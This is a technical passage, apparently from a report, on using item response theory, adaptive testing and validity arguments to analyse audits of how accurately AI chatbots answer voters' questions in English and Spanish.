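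The last step is to fix the scale. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, usually by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation of the abilities, a measure of their spread, to 1.

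Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead treated each of 38 whole benchmarks as a single item. They gave one of them, a commonsense test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, Claude 2.0 had an ability of 1.40, the first version of GPT-4 had 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Because these numbers mean little alone, Ho and colleagues suggest reading them as distances between products that people have used. For example, one version of OpenAI's o1-mini was better than GPT-4 by about half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

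### Linking two audits through anchor items

If a spring audit and an autumn audit each set the average ability of their own systems to 0, the two zeros are different whenever the autumn systems are better. Anchor items, which appear in both audits, give the exchange rate. Suppose that three anchors come out as follows:

| Anchor item | Difficulty in the spring fit | Difficulty in the autumn fit |
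|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The questions haven't changed, so the differences must come from the scales. The anchors average 0.5 in spring and −0.5 in autumn, and they are 1.5 units apart in spring but only 1 unit apart in autumn. The conversion that matches both the spread and the average is

spring value = 1.5 × autumn value + 1.25

A chatbot with an ability of 0.5 in the autumn audit therefore has an ability of 2.0 on the spring scale. The analyst can compare it with every chatbot from the spring, even though most of the questions were different. Psychometricians call this mean-sigma linking. Real anchor questions never all fit one conversion exactly, so the method uses the average and spread of their difficulties rather than any single question.

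An anchor must be the same item in both audits, with the same answer key. If a legislature moves a registration deadline between spring and autumn, a question about that deadline may become harder for every chatbot. An analyst who kept it as an anchor would mistake part of the change in the question's difficulty for a difference between the scales, and every converted ability estimate would be wrong.

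Test-takers can also link separate sets of questions. Li and colleagues divided their items into blocks, fitted each block separately, and aligned the results using the language models, which had all answered every item. This is riskier for audits of commercial chatbots because companies update them without changing the name, so the "ChatGPT" in one audit may be a different system from the "ChatGPT" in another a few months later.

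Two groups of items can be linked through a third, even if no test-taker answers both. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, gives an example with four groups of ten items. Every test-taker answers the first group and at most one other, which is enough to place all 40 items on one scale. Ho and colleagues relied on such overlaps. They had 1,324 scores for 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

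Election auditors could do the same with a little coordination, for instance by all including the same 20 questions. The four US audits of 2026 used separate question sets and scoring rules, so an analyst would have to rerun some of the questions to put the results on one scale.

### Why items that everyone passes or fails measure little

Some items help to locate a system's ability much more than others. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for the two-parameter model is

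I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the chance that this particular system answers the item correctly. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, where it equals 0.25, and it shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. When a correct answer is almost certain, seeing one adds almost nothing.

A test's total information is the sum of the information from each item, and the standard error of the ability estimate (roughly, the typical size of its chance error) is one divided by the square root of that total. Questions that are easy for a system add little information, so an auditor needs many more of them to reach the same precision. With a discrimination of 1, bringing the standard error down to 0.3 takes about 45 items if the system has an even chance of answering each correctly, but more than 1,100 if it has a 99% chance.

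The two audits from the earlier example therefore also differ in precision. With 100 items each, the mostly easy audit estimates the stronger system's ability with a standard error of 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the mostly hard one. An audit that repeats the same basic questions every year becomes less precise as chatbots improve.

Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples the information it gives about a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty, because discrimination is squared in the information formula. The gain shrinks as ability and difficulty move apart. When they differ by two units, an item with a discrimination of 2 gives less information than one with a discrimination of 1, because the outcome on the more discriminating item is already close to certain.

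Sometimes every system answers a question correctly, or every system answers it incorrectly, as with the workshop's questions about the 2020 election and about registering in Nevada. Neither question helps to rank the five chatbots. Researchers also can't estimate the difficulty of such items, except to say that it is below or above the ability of every system tested. They usually drop these items before fitting the item response model. Land and Bikel removed 8% of their items because every chatbot-style model gave the same answer, but they looked separately at those that all the models got "wrong", since a faulty answer key could explain the agreement.

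### Recent uses on AI systems

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used Fisher information to choose questions one at a time. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models at between 61 and 94 points during their training. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's ability and picked the unused question with the most information at that level, so weaker models got easier questions.

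To see whether the scores meant anything beyond the test, Hofmann and colleagues checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that covers the same skill. Their design separates the effect of the statistical model from the effect of choosing items:

| Method | Average rank error, 10 items | Average rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation during training, 10 items | Fluctuation during training, 500 items |
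|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percent correct | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, fitted ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, fitted ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Lower is better in every column. With ten items, replacing percent correct with ability removes more than half of the avoidable rank error, and choosing the items removes the rest. With 500 random items, ability predicts ranks only slightly better than percent correct and fluctuates slightly more, so the steadier scores on a long test come from choosing the items.

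The method also largely avoided questions with wrong answer keys, because such questions tend to do a poor job of separating stronger models from weaker ones. A test of 100 randomly drawn questions contained 0.75 of them on average, compared with 0.01 for a test chosen by the method.

Percent correct is not a useful figure to publish from an adaptive test. The test repeatedly selects questions that the system has a roughly even chance of answering correctly, so strong and weak systems both drift towards 50%. An election auditor who chose questions this way would have to report ability estimates, or accuracy rates calculated from them.

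In the largest of the three studies, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and avoids common falsehoods. Removing items with no variation or no valid answers left 5,067. Discrimination differed roughly tenfold between items within each benchmark, and the Rasch model, which assumes it is equal, failed on all eight. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and by only one of two criteria. The two-parameter model is therefore a sensible first choice for free-text answers scored right or wrong, if there are enough data to fit it.

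Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then estimated the item parameters using three-quarters of the language models and used them to predict full benchmark scores for the rest. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items gave 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, at 1% to 3% of the cost of the full test. With 50 items, however, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive selection is most useful when each answer takes a lot of work to score, as when election officials have to check every deadline and link by hand.

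They also used the fitted abilities to tell systems apart. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of language models on at least one benchmark. An election auditor could run a short test of this kind before each round to check whether a company has replaced the system behind a product. The eight benchmarks did not measure one common ability, though, and election questions may not either.

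In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark score as a system's average performance over the difficulties that the benchmark happens to contain. The two-audit example is one case of this. They then ask how much the result could differ under the mix of difficulties that the benchmark's users care about.

A benchmark whose mix of question difficulties differs from the intended mix can distort the performance gap between two systems, but only by a limited amount. With difficulty measured from 0 to 1, let W be the average distance the questions would have to move along that scale to match the intended mix. Let L be the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. The gap on the benchmark then differs from the gap under the intended mix by at most L × W. If the gap under the intended mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark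 ranks the two systems correctly.

For MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, W was 0.164 when the intended mix was an even spread of difficulties. If the gap between two systems changes by at most 5 percentage points for each tenth of the difficulty scale, L is 0.5, and the benchmark can misstate the gap by up to L × W, or about 8 points.

Sun and colleagues used the Rasch model to estimate question difficulty for 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. For most benchmarks, they used 12 language models and up to 32 runs per item. Ten benchmarks had a W of at least 0.10. Eight had a gap in difficulty coverage at least a tenth of the scale wide, and a system could improve on questions in that gap without any change in its score. Sun and colleagues use an even spread of difficulty only as a default when the right mix is unknown. There is no particular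 reason to expect it to match voters' questions, which may be mostly easy.

If two systems differ only in ability, the stronger one has the higher expected score on any mix of questions. Expected scores can then rank them wrongly only when the systems take different audits, as in the two-audit example. When both answer the same questions, their ranking can change with the mix of easy and hard questions only if one system is better on the easy questions and the other is better on the hard ones.

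None of these studies covers voting questions, and as of December 2026 no election audit appears to have published an item response model fitted to its results. One obstacle is that audits test few systems. Livingston writes that most experts would want at least 150 responses per item for the Rasch model and 250 for the two-parameter model, whereas ISD had six per item in English.

### From ability back to an error rate

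Knowing that a chatbot has an ability score of 1.4 doesn't help a voter who asks it for a registration deadline. Voters care how often its answers to real questions are wrong. An audit that replaced the error rate with this abstract score would be harder for them to understand and no more useful.

The objection is right about what to tell the public, but it isn't a reason to leave difficulty out of the analysis. Fitted abilities and difficulties can be turned back into a percentage for any mix of questions that someone is willing to state. If wⱼ is the share of item j in the mix and Pⱼ(θ) is the chance that a system of ability θ answers it correctly, the expected accuracy is

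Σ wⱼPⱼ(θ)

Suppose that half of voters' questions are as hard as the easy items in the earlier example, and the other half are as hard as the difficult ones. The system of ability 1 would answer 57% correctly and the system of ability 2 would answer 73%. Unlike the earlier scores of 76% and 59%, these can be compared fairly, even though neither audit used that mix and neither organisation had to test both systems.

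There is some evidence that this conversion works. Li and colleagues estimated abilities from short adaptive tests and used them to calculate what each language model would have scored on the full benchmark. The calculated scores closely matched the actual scores on all five benchmarks.

An auditor can also reweight the accuracy on each type of question without an item response model. This is simpler, and preferable when every system has answered enough questions of every type. The model is useful when systems have answered different questions, since it predicts results on questions a system never saw. Those predictions are weakest for questions harder than any in the audit. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no system solved all get the same maximum difficulty, whether they are slightly harder than the solved ones or nearly impossible.

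Items that contribute little to measuring ability still belong in the error rate. If every chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline for Nevada, the question can't help rank the chatbots, but every voter who asks it gets a wrong answer. An auditor can leave such items out when fitting the model, then include their observed results when calculating the error rate, with each item weighted by its share of the question mix.

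## When one ability score is not enough: languages, states and shared sources

An ability score from one audit can predict results on another mix of questions only if two assumptions hold. The first is that the questions have one dimension, so a single number captures how good a system is at all of them. A chatbot that does better than another on English questions about Texas should then also be more likely to answer a Spanish question about Utah correctly. The second is local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are known, the result on one answer doesn't help predict the result on any other. Estimating abilities and difficulties requires this independence across both systems and questions. Checks for faulty questions often rely on the same assumptions, which *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists for two common methods.

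Questions on one subject can test more than one ability. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each of their eight safety benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. How strictly a model refused requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was, with a correlation of 0.01. Election questions all concern voting, but they differ in language, in state and in the web pages that hold the answers.

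### The gap between English and Spanish

ISD also asked the same six models its 150 voter questions in Spanish. Complete and accurate answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute about 64% of this drop to incomplete answers. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. The language gap is therefore 16 percentage points if incomplete answers count as wrong, but 6 points if they don't.

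| Model | English | Spanish | Drop in percentage points | Drop in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% | more than 20 | about 1.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 | 0.9 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% | 23 | 0.9 |

The Rasch model measures ability in log odds. If Spanish made every question harder by the same amount for every model, the last column would be roughly constant. It ranges from 0.4 to about 1.2, although some of that spread is chance, because each model answered each question only once per language. Sonnet and DeepSeek were one point apart in English and ten points apart in Spanish, so their English scores would be a poor guide for a voter deciding which one to ask in Spanish.

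Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so length doesn't explain the omissions. Some may have occurred because the models didn't search the web. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than a tenth were. The gap between the languages also depends on the task. When questions contained false claims about elections, the models rejected the claims 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish.

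### Questions that shift in translation

A general drop in Spanish is different from a problem with particular questions. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder under one condition, such as another language, for systems of equal overall ability. In the Rasch model, the log odds of a correct Spanish answer can be written as

θ − b − δ − d

where θ is ability and b is the item's difficulty in English. The general drop, δ, is the same for every item, while d is the extra shift of this item alone. Differential item functioning means that d is not zero.

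To test for it, an auditor asks the same systems matched questions in both languages, uses the same answer key, and estimates each item's difficulty in each language. The average change in difficulty across a set of anchor items gives the general drop. The auditor subtracts this from every other item's change and checks whether the remainder is larger than chance would produce.

The choice of anchors matters because an auditor cannot separate δ from d using the answers alone. Adding one unit to the general drop and subtracting one from every item's own shift leaves all the predictions unchanged. In human testing, researchers compare people of equal ability from two language groups. An AI audit gives both language versions to the same systems, whose ability may depend on the language, so the auditor must assume that the anchors have no shift of their own.

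Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran such a test with about 100 open models. They used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Among translated multiple-choice exam questions, 21% of the tested items shifted significantly in difficulty between English and Spanish, and 69% between English and Swahili. The average Spanish shift, ignoring direction, was 1.05 units, enough to change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 26% or 74%. Estimation error inflates that average because shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots with web search.

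ISD's results contain a likely example. When users asked whether they could vote by mail in a given state, 77% of English answers were complete and accurate, but only 42% of Spanish ones were. The general drop from English to Spanish, measured in log odds, would have lowered the figure to about 63%. The remaining 21 points suggest a shift specific to this question, but ISD highlighted the question because the result was so poor, and an extreme result is partly due to chance.

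The two versions also didn't always match. In English, the Pennsylvania question goes on to ask whether voters must request a mail ballot every year, but the Spanish version leaves this out. At least seven of the 150 Spanish questions drop a part like this. If analysts expected the missing part in both languages, the shorter question would look harder. This can't account for most of the gap, because seven of 150 questions make up less than five points of the overall score.

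If accuracy is generally lower in Spanish, the developer needs to improve the model's Spanish performance, and the auditor can report the two languages separately. If the difficulty of a single question shifts, the cause may be the translation, the answer key or a missing Spanish page on an official website. De la Fuente and colleagues found that literal translation sometimes confused polling places with county election offices. An auditor should correct a faulty translation before scoring, but keep a sound question that is harder in Spanish, because Spanish-speaking voters will face the same difficulty. Neither kind of question can serve as an anchor for comparing the two languages.

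### Arizona, Ohio and North Carolina

The three states with the lowest accuracy in ISD's test had two different patterns.

| State | Best model | Worst model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 70% | 47% | 23 |
| Ohio | 83% | 30% | 53 |
| North Carolina | 87% | 27% | 60 |

De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that current information about Arizona was hard for every model to find, while the wide differences between models in Ohio and North Carolina reflect their capabilities. If at least one model finds and explains the rules well, the information must be available.

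Some arithmetic supports this reading. The state scores are consistent with 30 responses per model but not 15, so they appear to combine English and Spanish. If six equally good models each gave 30 answers, chance alone would typically put the best and worst about 23 points apart, which is the gap in Arizona. The gaps in the other two states are more than twice as large.

Over both languages and all ten states, however, GPT-5.5 scored 86% and Muse Spark about 50%. If Arizona's questions were simply harder, by enough to lower GPT-5.5's score to 70%, the Rasch model would predict a score of about 28% for Muse Spark, but no model scored below 47% there. The best model lost much of its advantage in Arizona while the weakest lost little, as one would expect if the state had some questions that no model could answer.

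ISD connects the Arizona pattern to a changed deadline for correcting a mismatched signature, which five of the six models got wrong. That question can explain only part of the pattern, because it accounts for two of each model's 30 responses, or at most 7 percentage points. To find out whether sources were the problem, an auditor could repeat the failed questions with the current official page in the prompt. A model that then answered correctly could explain the rule but had not found it the first time.

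### One stale page, several wrong answers

Several chatbots can make the same mistake because they read the same document. For example, a state may change a deadline while an old page or PDF stays on an official website. The chatbots search the web and favour government sources, which made up 60% of all citations in answers to ISD's voter questions and 95% of GPT-5.5's citations. If their searches return the old document, each chatbot repeats the old deadline in its own words, and the auditor records five or six wrong answers with a single cause.

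Suppose six chatbots each get 20% of answers wrong. If their errors are independent, all six will be wrong on about 6 questions in 100,000. Now suppose all six get 10% of the questions wrong because they rely on the same outdated pages, and make independent errors on one-ninth of the rest. Each chatbot still has an error rate of 20%, but all six are wrong on about 10% of the questions. When one chatbot gives a wrong answer, the chance that a second one is also wrong rises from 20% to 56%. Voters who check one chatbot against another therefore get much less protection than they would if the errors were independent.

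Language models often make mistakes together even without a shared web page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among those from the same developer. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between n systems into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items; if they had been independent, the expected number was less than one. With the same correlation, six chatbots would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

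Part of such a correlation comes from some questions being hard for everyone, which an item response model already accounts for. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which eight models answered 20 prompts 100 times each. The correlation between two models' answers reached 0.69 across prompts but stayed between −0.10 and 0.15 within a single prompt. If a stale page misleads every chatbot equally on one question, the item response model will therefore just estimate a high difficulty for that question.

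Local independence fails when some chatbots, but not others, retrieve a page that affects their answers to several questions. ISD asked about Arizona's deadlines for correcting a mismatched signature and for correcting a provisional ballot. If an old page gives both deadlines, a chatbot that relies on it may get both questions wrong. The item response model would count the two errors as separate signs of low ability, so the standard error would be too small.

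Psychometricians check for this problem with a statistic called Q3, which subtracts the predicted probability from each actual result and measures whether the differences for two items are correlated across test-takers. Li and colleagues found average values close to zero on standard benchmarks. On two of them, only about 1% of item pairs exceeded a common threshold for dependence. But those benchmarks don't require web searches, and they had far more test-takers than an election audit. A correlation across six chatbots would be too noisy to use, so election auditors would do better to record the cited pages and group questions that depend on the same one.

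### Mapping which systems do well on which questions

A model with more than one dimension can show where two systems with similar scores differ. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied the latent space item response model (LSIRM), which places systems and questions on the same map. It sets the log odds of a correct answer to

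θ + β − distance

where θ is the system's overall performance and β is the question's easiness, or its difficulty with the sign reversed. The last term is the distance between the system and the question on the map. A system has a better chance on nearby questions than on distant ones that are equally easy. Only the distances matter, so the map's axes have no meaning of their own.

Luo and colleagues fitted the map to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 3,253 correctly and a DeepSeek model answered 3,239 correctly, yet on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the test, only one of the two was right.

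The map doesn't explain such differences by itself. The questions in Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles, formed two clusters, which turned out to be the questions with the correct answer "Yes" and those with the correct answer "No". One model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, while another did the reverse. Each scored about 50%, with no sign that it could tell the two kinds apart. An election audit with many questions like "Can I vote by mail?" could likewise reward a chatbot that tends to say yes. Other clusters might contain questions that share a language, a state or a source website.

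To allow for these tendencies, Luo and colleagues added a term for how well each model did on questions with a particular correct answer. Leaving that term out of the final score moved the Phi model from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. This adjustment doesn't necessarily improve a ranking. In a separate test of 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the rank correlation with a scoring method that didn't use answer labels from 0.98 to 0.88.

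### Fitting a model to six systems

Human tests can have thousands of test-takers, but an election audit has six or seven systems. A two-dimensional LSIRM for ISD's English test would have to estimate 468 numbers from 900 answers. Even the Rasch model gives imprecise estimates with so few systems. If three of six systems answer a question correctly, its estimated difficulty has a standard error of about 0.8, even if the systems' abilities are already known. The 95% interval for an average system's chance of answering that question correctly then runs from 17% to 83%.

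Running the same systems again doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu note that repeated runs reduce the noise in each system's answers but add no new systems. In their simulations, the error in estimates of question difficulty shrank with the square root of the number of systems, so halving it would take 24 systems instead of six. The error in estimates of a system's ability shrank with the square root of the number of questions. An audit of six systems with 150 questions can therefore estimate the systems' abilities much more precisely than the questions' difficulties.

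One remedy is to use priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before seeing the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. With priors that discouraged extreme values, the figure was 68%. But that study had up to 192 models. With six, a typical prior on difficulty (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1) would supply about 40% of the estimate for the question in the example above, and the models' answers would supply the rest.

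A hierarchical logistic model can work with less data. It predicts whether an answer is correct from the system, language, state and topic, and treats the remaining differences between questions as random variation. It uses partial pooling, which pulls results based on few answers towards the overall average. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends such models for AI evaluations with sparse data. For example, a chatbot might average 50% across states but score 27% on 30 answers for one state. If its true accuracy typically varies by 10 points between states, partial pooling would estimate about 37% for that state. This makes misleadingly extreme estimates less likely, but it can also hide a state where the chatbot's accuracy really is that low.

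An auditor can also run the questions on dozens of other models to estimate each question's difficulty, then place the six chatbots on that scale. Several versions of one developer's model would add less information than the same number of unrelated models, because they share errors. Different questions may also be hard for a model without web search, especially those about recent changes. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from two leaderboards and found that the 22 models on both tended to get higher ability scores from one leaderboard than from the other, mostly because the leaderboards recorded answers differently. The other models therefore need the same prompts, search access and scoring as the six chatbots.

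*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) provides some evidence that item response theory can work with as few as 8 to 12 systems. However, its experiments outside language processing used artificial data generated by the two-parameter model itself, so they test how well the method works when its assumptions are true. Those assumptions may not hold for election questions.

The simplest solution is to drop ability estimates and report accuracy by stratum, with a separate figure for each language, state or topic. If every system has answered the same questions, these figures describe the results without assuming a single ability dimension or local independence. The samples can be small, though. In ISD's test, a single state in one language gives only 15 answers per model. For an audit of only six systems, reporting by stratum is still the better choice, with a hierarchical model where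 the strata are small. Estimating a separate difficulty for each question becomes worthwhile when auditors share anchor items and can pool results from dozens of comparable systems.

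## Whether the test questions stand for what voters ask

Separate figures for each language, state or topic describe how chatbots did on one set of questions. Most readers want to know more broadly whether voters can rely on chatbots. In psychometrics, a test result is valid for a claim to the extent that evidence and reasoning support inferring the claim from the result.

### Competing accounts of validity

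*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes four ways of validating a test. Two compare its scores with an outside criterion, such as later success in a job. The other two, content validity and construct validity, matter more for election audits.

A test has content validity if its questions are a sample of all the questions the investigator cares about. A teacher who draws 50 words at random from the 2,000 a class had to learn can claim content validity for a spelling test. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers suppose people have and expect test results to reflect. Construct validity matters when no set of questions and no outside criterion fully defines the attribute, so researchers need several kinds of evidence. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on an anxiety test rise with friends' ratings of tenseness but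 are almost unrelated to social class.

An audit result can describe a sample of answers or measure a general quality, such as reliability. The statement that 12% of answers to voters' questions were outdated or inaccurate describes a sample, so it requires a definition of the full set of voters' questions that the sample represents. The statement that chatbots are unreliable is about a general quality, so it requires evidence that the same systems also do badly on other tests of election information, and that the scores don't mainly reflect something else, such as whether web search was on.

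Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), combined these types of validity into one. In this view, validity depends on how people interpret and use scores, so the same test can be valid for one use and not another. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means a test is too narrow, as an election audit would be if it left out mail ballots. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the skill being tested affects the scores, as when a mathematics test in difficult English gives poor readers marks that are too low. Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test, intended or not, as evidence about its validity.

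Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, objected to this broad approach. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand, whatever people do with the reading. On their definition, whether a regulator should act on an audit is a separate question from whether the audit is valid.

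Chatbots may not have a single attribute of "reliability on civic information", because the gaps in accuracy between chatbots vary with the language and the state. That would undermine general claims about their reliability, but a count of wrong answers to a good sample of voters' questions would still be useful.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a more practical approach, the validity argument, which is the chain of reasons leading from test scores to the claim made on their basis. The investigator states the claim, lists the inferences it depends on, and checks each of them. According to *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, Kane wanted to simplify validation and rejected the idea that every test needs every kind of evidence. For the claim that chatbots are unreliable for voters, Kane's four inferences look like this:

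| Inference | What it assumes about an election audit | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The marks correctly record which answers were wrong | Tested scoring rules, trained raters |
| Generalisation | Other questions of the same kind would give a similar score | A sampling plan, enough questions |
| Extrapolation | Voters get similar answers when they use chatbots themselves | Realistic test conditions, comparison with real use |
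| Decision | The result justifies advice to voters or regulation | Knowledge of what the advice or regulation would do |

Several of the examples in the last column come from *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer that sets out the same framework. If the argument fails at any row, it also fails for every row below. Even an audit with perfect scoring can provide little evidence about the answers voters get if its questions are unusual.

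### From answers to a score

Scorers make mistakes, and audits of the same answers can differ because they use different rules. Conditions unrelated to a model's knowledge can also change its score. In the January 2024 workshop, limits on each model's output length cut off some long answers, and the raters judged them as they stood. A deadline missing from one of these answers may have been in the part that was cut off.

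The workshop's results held up under other ways of counting. Proof News recalculated them from the share of individual votes, and again by averaging over teams, since some teams were stricter than others. The percentages changed, but all the models still had many inaccurate answers. De la Fuente and colleagues checked a different weakness in ISD's audit. They took the 25 state-question pairs on which the English and Spanish codes differed most, and analysts reread those 300 responses side by side to see whether the answers actually differed in quality. These checks support the scoring inference for each audit, but they can't show that the two audits would have given the same answer the same score.

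### From the score to other voting questions

ISD's headline rate comes from ten states. De la Fuente and colleagues chose them partly for recent or disputed rules, pending bills and a history of controversy, so they warn against treating the rate as a national estimate. In such states a chatbot is more likely to be out of date or to find conflicting claims.

Results varied too much among the ten states to tell us much about the other 40. In Georgia 7% of responses were outdated or inaccurate, and in Ohio 28% were. If all the other states resembled Georgia, the average over 50 states would be 8% or 9%. If they all resembled Ohio, it would be about 25%. The average is probably nearer the lower figure, because ISD picked states where it expected trouble. But it could be nearer the higher one, because disputed states also attract journalists and fact-checkers, whose articles a chatbot can find,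 while a quiet state may have little online beyond one official page.

Accuracy figures depend on the wording of the questions as well as the choice of states. ISD's questions about the four-digit field on Utah's mail ballots, which has a signature check as a fallback, show how much what the user asks can matter.

| Type of question | Responses | Mentioned the digits | Explained the signature fallback |
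|---|---|---|---|
| Directly about the identification rule | 12 | The question itself raised them | 10 |
| More broadly about voting by mail | 36 | 9 | 4 |

The fallback appeared in 83% of the answers to the direct question and in 11% of the answers to the broader ones. The models could evidently provide the information when asked for it directly, but they seldom included it otherwise. An auditor who expected the fallback in every answer would conclude that the models knew the rule well if the test used only the direct question, and that they hardly knew it if the test used only the broader ones.

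Five of the 36 broader answers mentioned the digits but not the fallback. These answers are arguably worse than the 27 that left out both, because a voter who can't supply the digits may wrongly conclude that the ballot won't count.

A test needs both wordings. A voter holding a ballot with an empty box will probably ask about the box, while one who has never voted by mail will ask how it works and can't ask about a box they have never heard of. The right mix depends on how many voters are in each position, and ISD's audit has no data on that.

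Generalising from elections to civic information as a whole is riskier still. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that elections get more attention from officials, civic groups and the press than any other civic process. A chatbot answering a question about mail ballots can draw on statutes, voter guides and news stories, but it may have much less to draw on for a less visible process. A good score on voting questions therefore doesn't show that its other civic answers are as accurate.

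### What is known about voters' questions

To define the range of questions voters ask, an auditor would ideally start from what people type into chatbots. Proof News noted in 2024 that AI companies did not release information about the kinds of queries they receive. Anthropic's account of the 2026 midterms gives categories of use, but they are too broad to set the share of questions about, say, mail-ballot deadlines.

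Other sources of test questions also have gaps. IFPG used Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into a search box, but people may word their questions differently to a chatbot. The election officials ISD consulted know what people ask at the counter or on the phone, but they don't hear from anyone who asks a chatbot instead.

Official lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) are the easiest source to collect. Rawte, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?*, gathered such questions and answers from state election websites across the country, and added those of the League of Women Voters, a civic non-profit. They then used a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that occur together in them. It produced eight topics:

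- party membership and primaries
- voter registration
- absentee voting
- security of voting equipment
- voter identification
- military and overseas voting
- candidates and campaign filing
- election day and polling places

An auditor can use this list to check that a test hasn't left out a major subject. But the number of questions on a subject is a poor guide to how often voters ask about it, because it depends on how much each office chose to publish. The collection has 135 official question-and-answer pairs for Michigan, 13 for Arizona and four for Arkansas. A random draw from the official pairs would select Michigan about 34 times as often as Arkansas, although Michigan has only about three times as many people.

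The mix of topics also doesn't match what voters ask. In Michigan's FAQs, the topic model gave administration and campaign filing almost twice the weight of voter registration (0.27 against 0.14), though few voters need to know the filing rules that candidates do. A test that copied those proportions would have a clear sampling plan but would still include too many questions that few voters need answered.

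Questions taken from FAQs may also be too easy. Each has an answer on an official page, often in nearly the same words as the question, so a chatbot that searches the web is likely to find it. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant easiness, as when some candidates already know the passage in a reading test well. The AI Democracy Projects took many of their questions from FAQ pages, but the models they tested in 2024 answered through developer interfaces, and many of the answers were still wrong. FAQ questions could give a larger advantage to a chatbot that searches the web.

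Chatbots aren't necessarily more accurate about states that publish more official answers. Rawte and colleagues ranked North Carolina among the top five states for FAQ coverage, but two years later it was among the three with the lowest accuracy in ISD's test. The rules, websites and chatbots could all have changed in between, so the comparison only rules out a simple link between the number of official answers and chatbot accuracy.

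### Developer interfaces and the products voters use

Even if the test questions perfectly represented what voters ask, voters might not get the answers that the auditors got. Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts called the results of the 2024 audit "meaningless" because the auditors had sent their questions to Llama 2 through a developer interface, while the public would use Meta AI, a chatbot then available only in WhatsApp and Instagram. He told Proof News that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most of the responses sent users to outside resources. Google also pointed out that the auditors had tested a developer service instead of its Gemini app.

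The auditors replied that these interfaces are one of the most meaningful ways to compare commercial systems because chatbots and many other products run on them. They named other researchers who test models this way, including the Stanford centre that publishes a leaderboard of AI models. They conceded that a voter using an app might have received a different response. Burke's Associated Press article, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* (2024), similarly called the method inexact but one way to judge what the models produce in real use.

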